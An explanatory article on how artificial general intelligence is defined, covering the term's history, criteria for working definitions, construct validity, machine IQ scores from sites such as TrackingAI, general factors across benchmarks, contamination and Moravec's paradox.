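# Defining AGI by IQ Scores, Object Permanence and Animal Comparisons, and Why Such Definitions Are Contested

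## What a definition of AGI has to do, and how a pseudodefinition falls short

People use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) loosely to mean artificial intelligence that is competent at many kinds of task, usually measured against human ability. Researchers, companies and commentators have proposed many stricter definitions, but none is generally accepted.

The looseness causes trouble when a system has a combination of abilities that people seldom have. Suppose an AI system outscores most adults on an IQ test but fails a question that a young child would answer, such as where a toy is after someone has put a box over it. Someone who takes AGI to mean a gifted person's test score will say the system is generally intelligent, while someone who takes it to mean at least a child's grasp of the everyday world will say it is not. The two may agree on every answer the system gave,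 and further testing will not settle their dispute, because they disagree about what the results would have to show for a system to count as AGI.

### Where the term comes from

*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on future arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, contains the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud meant AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace people in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could do jobs such as running a factory or planning a battle.

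The phrase was later coined a second time. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalled that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and needed a title less controversial than "Real AI". Goertzel had considered "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term for roughly the same thing, but disliked it because it implied that existing systems were weak and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later devised a formula for machine intelligence with Marcus Hutter, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

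In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says Legg's phrase caught on because some researchers thought their field had become too narrow. The standard example of narrow AI, a system built for a single task, was Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the new term as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those who did meaningful work and those who did not, although some of the narrow projects later helped the field advance.

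Goertzel saw weaknesses in the term "AGI". He wrote that no real system is ever totally general and that, outside abstract mathematics, nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. But he considered it an advantage that the term recalled the g factor, the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. The term therefore alluded to IQ testing from the start, though without any claim that a test score defines AGI.

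The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems call for different abilities and some abilities conflict with others. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. This is a good argument against the idea of a mind that is best at everything, but a weaker one against the comparative notion Goertzel defended, in which one system can be more general than another while both have limits.

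### Definition, operationalisation, threshold and indicator

Much of the dispute over AGI comes from confusing definitions, operationalisations, thresholds and indicators, and fever illustrates the differences. *Fever and Antipyretic Supported by Traditional Chinese Medicine* reports that an international commission of physiologists, after three revisions, defined fever as a rise in the set-point of body temperature, the level the body works to maintain. This definition states what fever is. To find out whether a patient has a fever, a nurse takes the patient's temperature. This procedure is an operationalisation, which turns the concept into something measurable. The nurse also needs a threshold, the temperature at which a reading counts as fever, and many clinical studies use 38 °C in the rectum or 37.5 °C in the armpit. Flushed skin is only an indicator, because it makes fever more likely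 but can also result from running up the stairs.

In most patients all of these agree, so confusing them usually does no harm. They disagree in hyperthermia, where the surroundings, a drug or a hormonal disturbance heats the body without changing its set-point. The thermometer may then read above 41 °C, but the patient has no fever by the physiologists' definition. The distinction matters for treatment because the usual fever-reducing drugs do not work on hyperthermia.

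Thresholds are largely conventions. The American College of Critical Care Medicine and the Infectious Diseases Society of America set the threshold for fever at a core temperature of 38.3 °C, according to *The pathophysiological basis and consequences of fever*. In *Fever phobia*, a survey of 621 caregivers of children at a hospital in China, about half set it at 38 °C, 40% at 37.5 °C and a tenth at 37 °C. Caregivers who choose a lower threshold start worrying sooner, but they haven't misunderstood what fever is.

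The two American societies go further and define fever as a temperature of 38.3 °C or more, whatever the cause. So a measurement and a cut-off can sometimes stand in for a definition. This can work well enough in a hospital, where doctors know what usually raises the reading and which conditions can be mistaken for fever.

Defining AGI as a machine with an IQ above 130 supplies an operationalisation (the test) and a threshold (130), but leaves out what the two are supposed to detect. Defining it as a machine that knows a hidden toy still exists supplies an indicator, drawn from child development. Either might turn out to be a useful sign. Doctors can treat a high temperature as a sign of fever because they know why fever raises temperature and when a high reading has another cause, such as overheating. There is no comparable accepted account of how machines' test results relate to general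 intelligence, so nobody can tell whether a high-scoring machine has it or scores well for some other reason.

### What makes one working definition better than another

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, argues in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that the lack of an agreed definition does not leave everyone free to pick one. He distinguishes two kinds of definition. A dictionary definition reports how people use a word, and for AI it is fairly clear: AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal editor can use that to decide whether a submission belongs in the journal, but a research project that took it as a goal would end in chaos. A project needs a working definition, which sets out how the researchers intend to use the word and therefore what they are trying to build.

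Wang compares working definitions using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced similar confusion over "probability" in 1950. Carnap's method, explication, replaces an inexact everyday concept (the explicandum) with an exact one (the explicatum), according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The new concept can be more or less satisfactory for a purpose, but not true or false. Carnap judged it by its similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

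Similarity ties the new concept to the old one. In Wang's reading, a definition of intelligence must therefore fit an ordinary human being, since the word was first used to describe people. It must also leave room for intelligent animals and machines, so it cannot rest on properties that only humans have. And it must exclude some things, such as a program that sorts a list, which most people do not regard as intelligent. Similarity need not be close. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) retells Carnap's example of the word "fish", which once covered whales and seals. Zoologists replaced the old concept with a narrower one that supports far more science.

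An exact definition must give a condition for deciding, in realistic cases, whether the word applies. If intelligence comes in degrees, as Wang thinks it does, the definition should at least help judge how much of it a system has. Defining intelligence as "thinking" or "having a mind" is not exact, because those terms are just as vague.

A definition based on a test score is most often at risk of failing the criterion of fruitfulness. For Carnap, a fruitful concept enters into many general laws, as temperature does. Wang adds that a working definition of intelligence should specify which features of the human mind builders must reproduce and which they may leave out. Exactness guarantees neither. Carnap mentions psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, hoped to find laws linking it to other quantities, and dropped it when they found none. Simplicity matters least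 and serves mainly to break ties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, similarity keeps the new concept on the subject, and the other criteria determine whether the replacement is worth making.

Chen, at the University of Tokyo, tests six definitions of intelligence against these criteria, looking for one that allows fair comparison between people and machines. The candidates are IQ scores and the ability to solve complex problems, maximise rewards, adapt to an environment, learn efficiently (the idea behind François Chollet's definition) or predict. The criteria would rule out a deliberately silly definition, such as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with what anyone means by intelligence.

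The IQ definition has a more serious origin in the work of the psychologist Edwin Boring, who proposed that measurable intelligence is simply what intelligence tests test. He granted that this was narrow but accepted it as a rigorous starting point. Chen finds that the definition worked well for people, since scores proved useful in psychology, education and law. It is less fruitful for machines, because developers can train a system on the same types of item that the tests contain, so a high score need not carry over to anything else. It also falls short on similarity, because taken literally it denies intelligence to infants, dogs and anyone who cannot sit the test. Even its exactness is less secure than it looks, because some researchers want separate IQ tests for machines, which would give "IQ" two meanings.

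Wang and Chen weigh such faults differently. Wang expects every choice of definition to be a compromise, like a weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights, so great strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Chen is stricter and rejects any definition with a serious deficiency on even one criterion. They also reach different definitions. Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, while Chen prefers the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. The criteria are therefore more useful for ruling out poor definitions than for choosing among respectable ones. That is still enough to contradict the view that all definitions are equally arbitrary, which is all Wang claims for them.

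### Construct validity

A good definition of AGI would leave open whether any given test detects AGI. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe a personality trait directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account of the idea in 1955. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI systems. A model that does well on an "intelligence" benchmark with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent, but if the validity is low, the score may be irrelevant or misleading.

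Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and they separate these from the claim someone bases on the result. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. A claim that a model "can reason" depends on the links between all of these, and any link can fail. The questions may cover only a small part of the phenomenon. They may also require something extra, such as an answer in a fixed format, so that a model loses marks for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Or the score may not predict how the model performs outside the test. For instance, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic with large numbers.

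Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles from leading conferences, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned a phenomenon whose meaning is contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers counted generously. An author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones could count as evidence. The reviewers' judgements were somewhat noisy, with moderate agreement on the sample of articles that two people read, but this noise is unlikely to explain the broad finding that researchers routinely report scores for abilities they have not clearly defined.

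Averaging the scores from many imperfect tests tends to cancel their independent errors, but not the errors they share. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a master's thesis at Oxford, applied to language models the kind of factor analysis that psychologists use on people. A single dominant factor emerged from the scores, much as g does in human data, but it appeared to be largely a proxy for model size. Bigger models did better on nearly every test. A reader who took that factor for general intelligence would, in good part, be measuring the number of parameters in each model.

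A test's validity also depends on who takes it. Mitchell points out that a machine with a given score on the bar exam, or on another test designed for people, can't necessarily do what a person with the same score can do. Examiners assume that human candidates have much that the exam never checks, such as an ordinary memory and an ordinary childhood. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports Stanford computer scientist Amelia Hardy's view that AGI evaluations are imperfect in the way that IQ tests are imperfect for people. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it may make AGI evaluations seem better than they are, because psychologists have had a century of human data to check IQ tests against.

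### Pseudodefinitions and the forms they take

Some critics would call a statement such as "AGI is a machine with an IQ of 130" a pseudodefinition. The word has no established technical sense. It applies to a statement that is phrased as a definition but gives only a sign of AGI, a test for it or a comparison.

Pseudodefinitions of AGI take several forms. Some require a test score, usually an IQ, or a pass mark on a benchmark. Others require a single elementary ability, often object permanence, the understanding that a thing continues to exist while it is out of sight. Others require a system to match an animal, such as a cat or an ape. A hybrid form counts systems with very high scores as AGI despite lapses in common sense.

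The hybrid provokes the sharpest disagreement because it accepts the critics' facts. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Gary Marcus accuses Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of having done something close to this in 2023, when they argued that leading language models could already perform competently at nearly any information task posed in words. Marcus thinks they fitted the definition to what systems happened to do, and he points to tasks that the models of the time did unreliably, such as writing a biography without inventing parts of it. Defenders can reply that we call people generally intelligent on the strength of less. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on Daily Nous, presents scholars' case that AGI has arrived, in which no single test is decisive and evidence accumulates. That is a reasonable way to treat indicators if one has said what they indicate. On the critics'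 side, *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the judgement that language models are in some important sense shallow beside a twelve-year-old, but concedes that nobody has yet defined precisely what is missing.

Many of the statements called pseudodefinitions were never meant as definitions. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 description of machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke was a forecast. The "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. It works well as a milestone, because a milestone only has to be difficult to reach and easy to recognise, and doesn't have to define general intelligence.

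A slogan of this sort causes trouble when people use it as a definition and announce that a system has met it. The letter *the easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence*, published by the education company deeplearning.ai, illustrates this with the word "sentience". If a researcher defines sentience as a robot's ability to recognise itself in a mirror, and a robot passes that test, newspapers can report that machines have become sentient. The report would be accurate by the new definition, but most readers would understand the word in its old sense.

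## IQ scores in people and in machines

People who claim that a machine has reached AGI sometimes cite its IQ. For a person, an IQ is a position within a population. Psychologists first give the test to a large sample of people, the norming sample, and work out the average result and the standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around the average. They then express anyone else's result as z, its distance from the average in standard deviations, and a formula puts z on the familiar scale:

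IQ = 100 + 15z

An IQ of 150 therefore means a z of 50/15, or 3.33. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 0.043% of people, or one in 2,330, score higher.

| IQ | z | People who score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 116 | 1.07 | 1 in 7 |
| 130 | 2.00 | 1 in 44 |
| 136 | 2.40 | 1 in 122 |
| 145 | 3.00 | 1 in 741 |
| 150 | 3.33 | 1 in 2,330 |

The rarities at the bottom of the table come more from the normal curve than from counting people, so even human IQ scores that high are extrapolations. The publisher of the WAIS-IV, a widely used test for adults, normed it on 2,200 people and could expect about one of them to score above 150. Psychologists also compare each adult only with others of a similar age, which leaves at most 200 people in a comparison group.

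The IQ scale has no unit of ability. Someone with an IQ of 150 isn't one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100, just as a runner who finishes tenth doesn't take ten times as long as the winner.

### The g factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Without this connection, a single score would be a poor summary of a person's abilities. The table below shows correlations between four tests, using invented figures of typical size. A correlation of 0 means that results on two tests are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together.

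| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Copying speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | 0.55 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Copying speed | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, even between vocabulary and the speed of copying symbols. The first principal component is the weighted average of the four tests that captures the most variation between people, 58% in this table. It is a simple version of the g factor. David Krakauer, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), says the figure is usually 40 to 60% for human tests. He also notes that g factors from independently built sets of tests correlate with one another above 0.95, and that g predicts school results, job performance and health.

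The g factor summarises how people differ, which does not establish that g is part of anyone's mind. In a population of people with exactly equal abilities, everyone could reason, learn and hold a conversation, but there would be no g factor because there would be no differences to correlate. Whether one mechanism inside each person produces the pattern seen in real populations is a separate question, which Krakauer marks by distinguishing psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a supposed cause.

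Psychologists have proposed explanations of the g factor that need no single cause. In Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, each test draws on many small mental processes, and scores correlate because the tests share some of those processes. In the mutualism theory, growth in one ability aids growth in others. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary learns more from reading, which improves both reasoning and vocabulary. Either mechanism would produce a g factor, so even if g is a real regularity in people, a machine with a high score does not necessarily contain whatever makes people intelligent.

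An overall IQ score can also hide large differences between a person's abilities. Of two children with an IQ of 100, one may be average at everything and the other far above average with words and far below average with visual puzzles. Some clinicians think the overall score means little when abilities are this uneven. The WISC-IV, a children's test, has several index scores, each of which combines several subtests. Dawn Flanagan and Alan Kaufman advised against interpreting the overall score when a child's highest and lowest index scores differ by 23 or more points. In 2007, Marley Watkins, Joseph Glutting and Pui-Wa Lei challenged this kind of rule, finding that overall IQ predicted reading and mathematics achievement about as well for children with uneven profiles as for other children.

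Both sides may be right, since an overall score can predict a child's school marks without showing what the child finds hard. But the defence of the overall score is based on outcomes for children with uneven profiles. It doesn't automatically apply to machines, whose profiles are often more uneven than any child's.

### Programs that took IQ tests before language models

Programs were solving items from intelligence tests by the early 1960s. Thomas Evans, a doctoral student of Marvin Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ANALOGY to solve problems of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?", which he took from tests for college students. Evans supplied each figure as a coded description of its lines and curves. The program divided the figures into parts, recorded relations such as "inside" and "above", and worked out rules that would turn A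 into B. It then looked for the answer figure that let it keep as much of one of these rules as possible when transforming C. ANALOGY solved only this kind of problem.

In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe reported on a program of about 960 lines that attempted whole IQ tests. It had separate routines for common types of question, such as continuing a series of numbers. It averaged 96 on a dozen published tests, close to the human mean of 100. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, depending largely on how many of the questions were of types it had routines for. Nobody thought the program had the mental ability of an ordinary person, and Sanghi and Dowe did not suggest that it did.

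Douglas Detterman, then editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged the makers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, to give it a battery of IQ tests. Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied in a 2012 paper, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, that a program with no real claim to intelligence had already earned an average score. They argued that human test designers choose items that separate people from one another, so they leave out what nearly everyone can do. A machine may lack exactly those abilities. Researchers later saw something similar when they gave part of a preschool IQ test to ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and got very uneven results.

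The argument was strongest against programs written for the test, such as Sanghi and Dowe's. Language models weakened it somewhat, because they could solve some IQ puzzles after being trained more generally to continue all kinds of text.

### TrackingAI and the Mensa Norway test

Most recent headlines about machine IQ come from TrackingAI, a website run by Maxim Lott. It uses the online *IQ Test* from Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of a society for people with IQs in the top 2%. The test has 35 puzzles and a 25-minute limit. In each puzzle, shapes fill eight squares of a three-by-three grid, and the test-taker picks the missing ninth from six options. Each correct answer earns one point, there is no penalty for wrong answers, and the IQ scale runs from 85 to 145. Mensa Norway describes the result as an indication of ability, not a substitute for a professional test.

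In March 2024, Lott reported in *AIs ranked by IQ* that GPT-4 had failed when he showed it the puzzles as pictures, sometimes because it misread the shapes, even though it reasoned correctly about what it thought it saw. He then described every puzzle in words, precisely enough for a clever blind person to draw it. GPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers out of 35 over two attempts, which gave it an IQ of 85. Anthropic's Claude 3, released that week, was the first model he had seen score above 100.

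Mensa Norway gives no scores below 85, so Lott extended the scale himself by subtracting three points for each further wrong answer. Guessing at random among six options gets about 5.8 of the 35 puzzles right, which is 7.2 fewer than the 13 needed for an IQ of 85 and yields a score of 63.5 on his scale. A person with that IQ would be in the lowest 1% of the population but could still do a great many things, while a program that only picks letters at random would get the same score.

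TrackingAI now gives text-only models a verbal description of each puzzle and shows the original picture to models that can process images. Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) adds that if a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask the question up to ten times and score the latest answer. The published score is the average of a model's seven most recent attempts.

The site also has a second set of pattern puzzles, which Lott keeps off the internet so that they are less likely to be in models' training data. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test in April 2025 and 116 on the unpublished one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. One person in 122 scores above 136, and one in seven scores above 116. The older GPT-4o scored 95 on the public test and 64 on the unpublished one, and 64 is about what random guessing would score on the public test.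 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 106 and 97.

The highest figure in circulation is 150, reported in April 2026 by CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*, which said that the model had outscored 99.96% of humanity. The percentage follows from the formula, but Mensa Norway's scale stops at 145, so neither a single valid score nor an average of them can reach 150. CryptoSlate does not explain the figure. It may have come from applying Lott's three points per question upwards as well, which would raise the score from 85 for 13 correct answers to 151 for a perfect 35, but this is only a guess. Other reports of TrackingAI's April data gave the model 145.

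Those reports also show how much depends on the way a model receives the puzzles. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* lists separate scores for the text and image versions of several models:

| Model, April 2026 | Puzzles in words | Puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |

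A year earlier, models had consistently done better on the verbal form. All of the top ten in June 2025 were text versions, according to Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025). By 2026, some models scored higher in words and others in images. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 72 points lower in words, a gap of nearly five standard deviations, and its verbal score was only about three puzzles better than chance. A fault in how the questions reached the model, or in how the site read its answers, seems more likely than an inability to reason about verbal descriptions. Either way, someone who saw only one of the two scores would badly misjudge the model.

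The best score on the unpublished puzzles has kept rising. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) put GPT-5.5 Pro in the lead with 130. By July 2026, two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, had reached 136, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). GPT-5.6 also scored 136 with images, so the gap between verbal and image scores had closed for at least one family of models.

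These scores are less exact than they look. CryptoSlate pointed out that TrackingAI published no margins of error with o3's scores. If one puzzle is worth about three points, a model that scores 136 solved only one more puzzle than a model that scores 133.

### Turning other results into an IQ

Pattern puzzles cover a narrow range of skills, and the engineer and investor Ryan Shea tried to do better with a site called AI IQ. VentureBeat (2026) described its method in May 2026. Shea takes twelve existing benchmarks and sorts them into four groups: abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. He converts each benchmark score into an IQ, derives a score for each group, and averages the four:

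IQ = ¼ (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic)

By this method, GPT-5.5 came first at about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 132 and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro near 131. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 75 in October 2023. The doubtful step is converting benchmark scores into IQs before averaging them. The averaging itself is harmless, although it gives a model with 160, 160, 130 and 90 the same 135 as a model with 135 in every group.

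Shea does that with what the site calls "hand-calibrated difficulty curves". He sets lower ceilings for tests he considers easy or likely to have leaked into training data, and he lowers a model's result when scores are missing. These are sensible precautions, and the site shows the shape of each curve. But the curves are based on Shea's judgement of how hard each test is, whereas psychologists base their conversion tables on how a sample of people scored. Nobody has given research-level mathematics problems to a cross-section of the public to find out which score corresponds to an IQ of 130.

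Humanity's Last Exam, one of the twelve, shows how little a raw score means by itself. Its designers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%. The scores were low partly because of how the designers chose the questions, and that choice also affects any IQ derived from the scores.

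Users told VentureBeat's reporters, or wrote on social media, that Shea's charts were easier to follow than a table of benchmarks and matched their own experience of the models. That is a fair defence of the site as a buyer's guide. Critics objected that models' abilities are too uneven to summarise in one number, and one pointed out that GPT-5.5 still failed half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks. A scale from 0 to 1,000 would serve buyers equally well, whereas calling the scores IQs adds a comparison with people that isn't based on any human data.

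Some commentators estimate a model's IQ from its ranking in a competition instead of from an IQ test. Suppose a model does as well as the top one in 10,000 contestants on a programming site. On a normal curve, that rank is 3.72 standard deviations above the mean, which converts to an IQ of about 156 (100 + 15 × 3.72). One problem with this method is that the contestants are not a random sample of the public.

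Even if they were, there would be a second problem. Programming skill and general ability are imperfectly correlated, so someone with very rare programming skill does not necessarily have equally rare general ability. If the correlation were 0.5, people with a z-score of 3.72 in programming would have an average IQ of 100 + 15 × 0.5 × 3.72, or about 128. The relevant correlation for machines is unknown.

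### What a machine's score supports

If a model solves as many Mensa puzzles as a person with an IQ of 136, it may still not have such a person's general ability. That conclusion assumes that the model solved the puzzles in a comparable way, that the test measures the same thing in models and people, and that it makes sense to compare the model with a human population.

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, threatens the first assumption. Mensa Norway's puzzles are on a public website, so a model may have been trained on them and their answers. A psychologist who learned that a candidate had seen the answer key would discard the result. The 20-point drop in o3's score on the unpublished puzzles is an unreliable measure of this effect, because those puzzles may be harder and TrackingAI has not documented how it converts either raw score well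 enough for outsiders to check.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models by a composite of benchmarks, rebuilt its index so that tests with private questions or withheld answers made up 60% of the weight. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, which outsiders can download and run, grew from 3 points to 12. This is what we would expect if developers of open-weight models had tuned them more heavily to public tests. But the company also changed several of the tests, and the new ones may just have suited the closed models better.

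Psychologists call the second assumption measurement invariance. A test is invariant between two groups if members with the same ability have the same chance of solving each item, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic test made up of English word problems fails this condition for children who are still learning English. They will score lower than fluent children who are equally good at arithmetic, because the test partly measures reading.

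IQ scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined several sets of such data in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004) and found that the tests lacked invariance, meaning they had not measured the same thing in the same way in earlier and later groups. The gains therefore could not be read simply as a rise in general intelligence. Since invariance can fail between people born a few decades apart, it cannot be assumed between people and language models.

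TrackingAI's own results suggest that an IQ test may not measure the same thing in models as in people. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 points lower when it received the puzzles as pictures, presumably because its vision was weaker than its reasoning. Nearly every sighted adult sees the shapes well enough that eyesight has little effect on their score, but for the model the picture test was largely a test of vision. Researchers could test for invariance by checking whether models and people find the same puzzles hard and make the same mistakes, but TrackingAI doesn't publish such a check with its scores.

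The third assumption is that the test-taker belongs to the reference population. An IQ of 145 ranks a person among people. For a machine, the same score shows how rare its number of correct answers would be among people, which is a legitimate comparison as long as nobody takes it for a rank among machines. If TrackingAI normed its test on the 26 entries in the April 2026 list, whose scores averaged 116 with a standard deviation of about 21, a model with a score of 145 would have an IQ of about 121. Its IQ would then fall whenever a company released a better competitor, even though the model had not changed.

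Defenders of these scores can point to the unpublished puzzles without claiming that the numbers are IQs in the full sense. The best result on those puzzles rose from 116 in April 2025 to 136 in July 2026. If Lott kept the puzzles and the scale the same, neither an error in the scale nor answers copied from the web can explain the rise. In 2024, The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported something similar about o1, which got 25 of the 35 public puzzles right and kept its lead over other models when Lott wrote new ones.

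This is good evidence that newer models have become better at solving pattern puzzles they have not seen before, but weaker evidence of any broader improvement. Books and websites contain many puzzles of this type, so a model can learn the usual tricks (rotate the shape, add the first two squares, alternate the colours) without seeing Lott's items. People can practise those tricks too, which is why psychologists avoid retesting someone too soon. The unpublished puzzles are also no longer wholly secret once Lott has submitted them to a company's servers.

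### A general factor among AI models

Defenders also argue that if models' results on very different tests rise and fall together, as people's do, a good result on one test is some evidence of ability on the rest. Researchers have checked for this pattern by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the subtests.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Krakauer, at the Santa Fe Institute, collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Across eight benchmarks, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.82, far higher than is usual among human tests. For the 19 models with results on all of five main benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

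Much of that strength comes from mixing old and new models. In a group of children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, scores on every benchmark will rise together in a sample that runs from early models to recent ones. Krakauer corrected for this by removing the part of each score that a model's release date could predict. The first component still captured 77%, so a general factor remains among models after accounting for their age.

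Krakauer's title refers to a decline in this factor. It accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. He attributes the drop to companies beginning to specialise rather than simply building larger models. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, the figure fell to 64% for models released from September 2024 onwards, but only four models had the necessary scores, too few for a significance test. Seven models is also a small sample, so it would take more data to establish whether the decline is real.

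After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer also finds that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turn negative, which he takes as a sign that models partly trade one skill for another. Most of this may be a mathematical artifact. The five tests contributed almost equally to the general factor, so removing it leaves remainders that must nearly add up to zero within each model. Their average correlation must then be close to −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24. This constraint doesn't determine which pairs stay positive, so his observation that hard mathematics correlated with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic with programming, may be more meaningful.

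A general factor does help the defenders. If one model beats another on mathematics, it is reasonable to expect it to do better on science questions too. But the factor describes differences between models, as g describes differences between people, and it would look the same if every model were far below or far above human ability. It also covers only what the benchmarks cover. Human g is taken seriously largely because it predicts things outside the test room, such as job performance, whereas the general factor in these studies comes entirely from exam-like tests. Kearns also found that such a factor largely tracks model size, which is another reason not to equate it with intelligence.

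Ilić and Gignac were also cautious about the name, and Krakauer reports that they preferred "artificial general achievement". *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) distinguishes achievement from intelligence. It defines human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to reach a novel goal by perceiving and thinking, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in an artificial system that works by computation. Achievement is success at what one has already learned or practised. A student who has drilled hundreds of past papers may get the same mark as one who has never seen such a problem, but only the second student's mark is good evidence of intelligence in this sense.

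Under this definition, a task's novelty matters more than its difficulty. Gignac and Szodorai therefore fault Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because it does not require the goals to be new. Ideally, they argue, a person taking a test should not know beforehand what type of questions it will contain. In 2024, after reviewing how developers train and test AI systems, they concluded that the evidence supported artificial achievement, and perhaps expertise, more than artificial intelligence.

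That verdict came before the models that raised the scores on Lott's unpublished puzzles. Those scores count against the crudest version of it, in which models only repeat stored answers. They don't refute the stricter version, because the puzzles were new examples of a familiar type. Arguably, hardly any human candidate meets the strict standard either, since most adults have seen a pattern puzzle somewhere, but a psychologist can find out roughly how much practice a person has had. An outside tester can rarely establish that a task was new to a model, because the companies that train the leading models seldom publish their training data.

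## High scores alongside failures of common sense

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and purposes that nearly all adults share and seldom state. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, quote the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who described it as what every schoolchild knows about the world and the methods for drawing obvious inferences from that knowledge. The inferences matter because nobody could memorise every case. A child who has never heard anyone mention pianos and bathtubs together can still work out that a piano won't fit in a bathtub.

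Common sense is hard to test because testers must write the questions down, and once those questions are online, they can be contaminated in the same way as IQ puzzles. Adult IQ tests don't help much because they leave out tasks that nearly everyone can do.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This broader pattern is now known as Moravec's paradox.

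Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, grasping and moving around obstacles for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made humans so good at these tasks that they don't notice how much work their brains are doing. Abstract reasoning is far more recent, and people find it hard because they have had little time to evolve the ability. A problem that people find hard may need only a fairly short program, so the difficulty of a task for people is a poor guide to how hard it will be to program.

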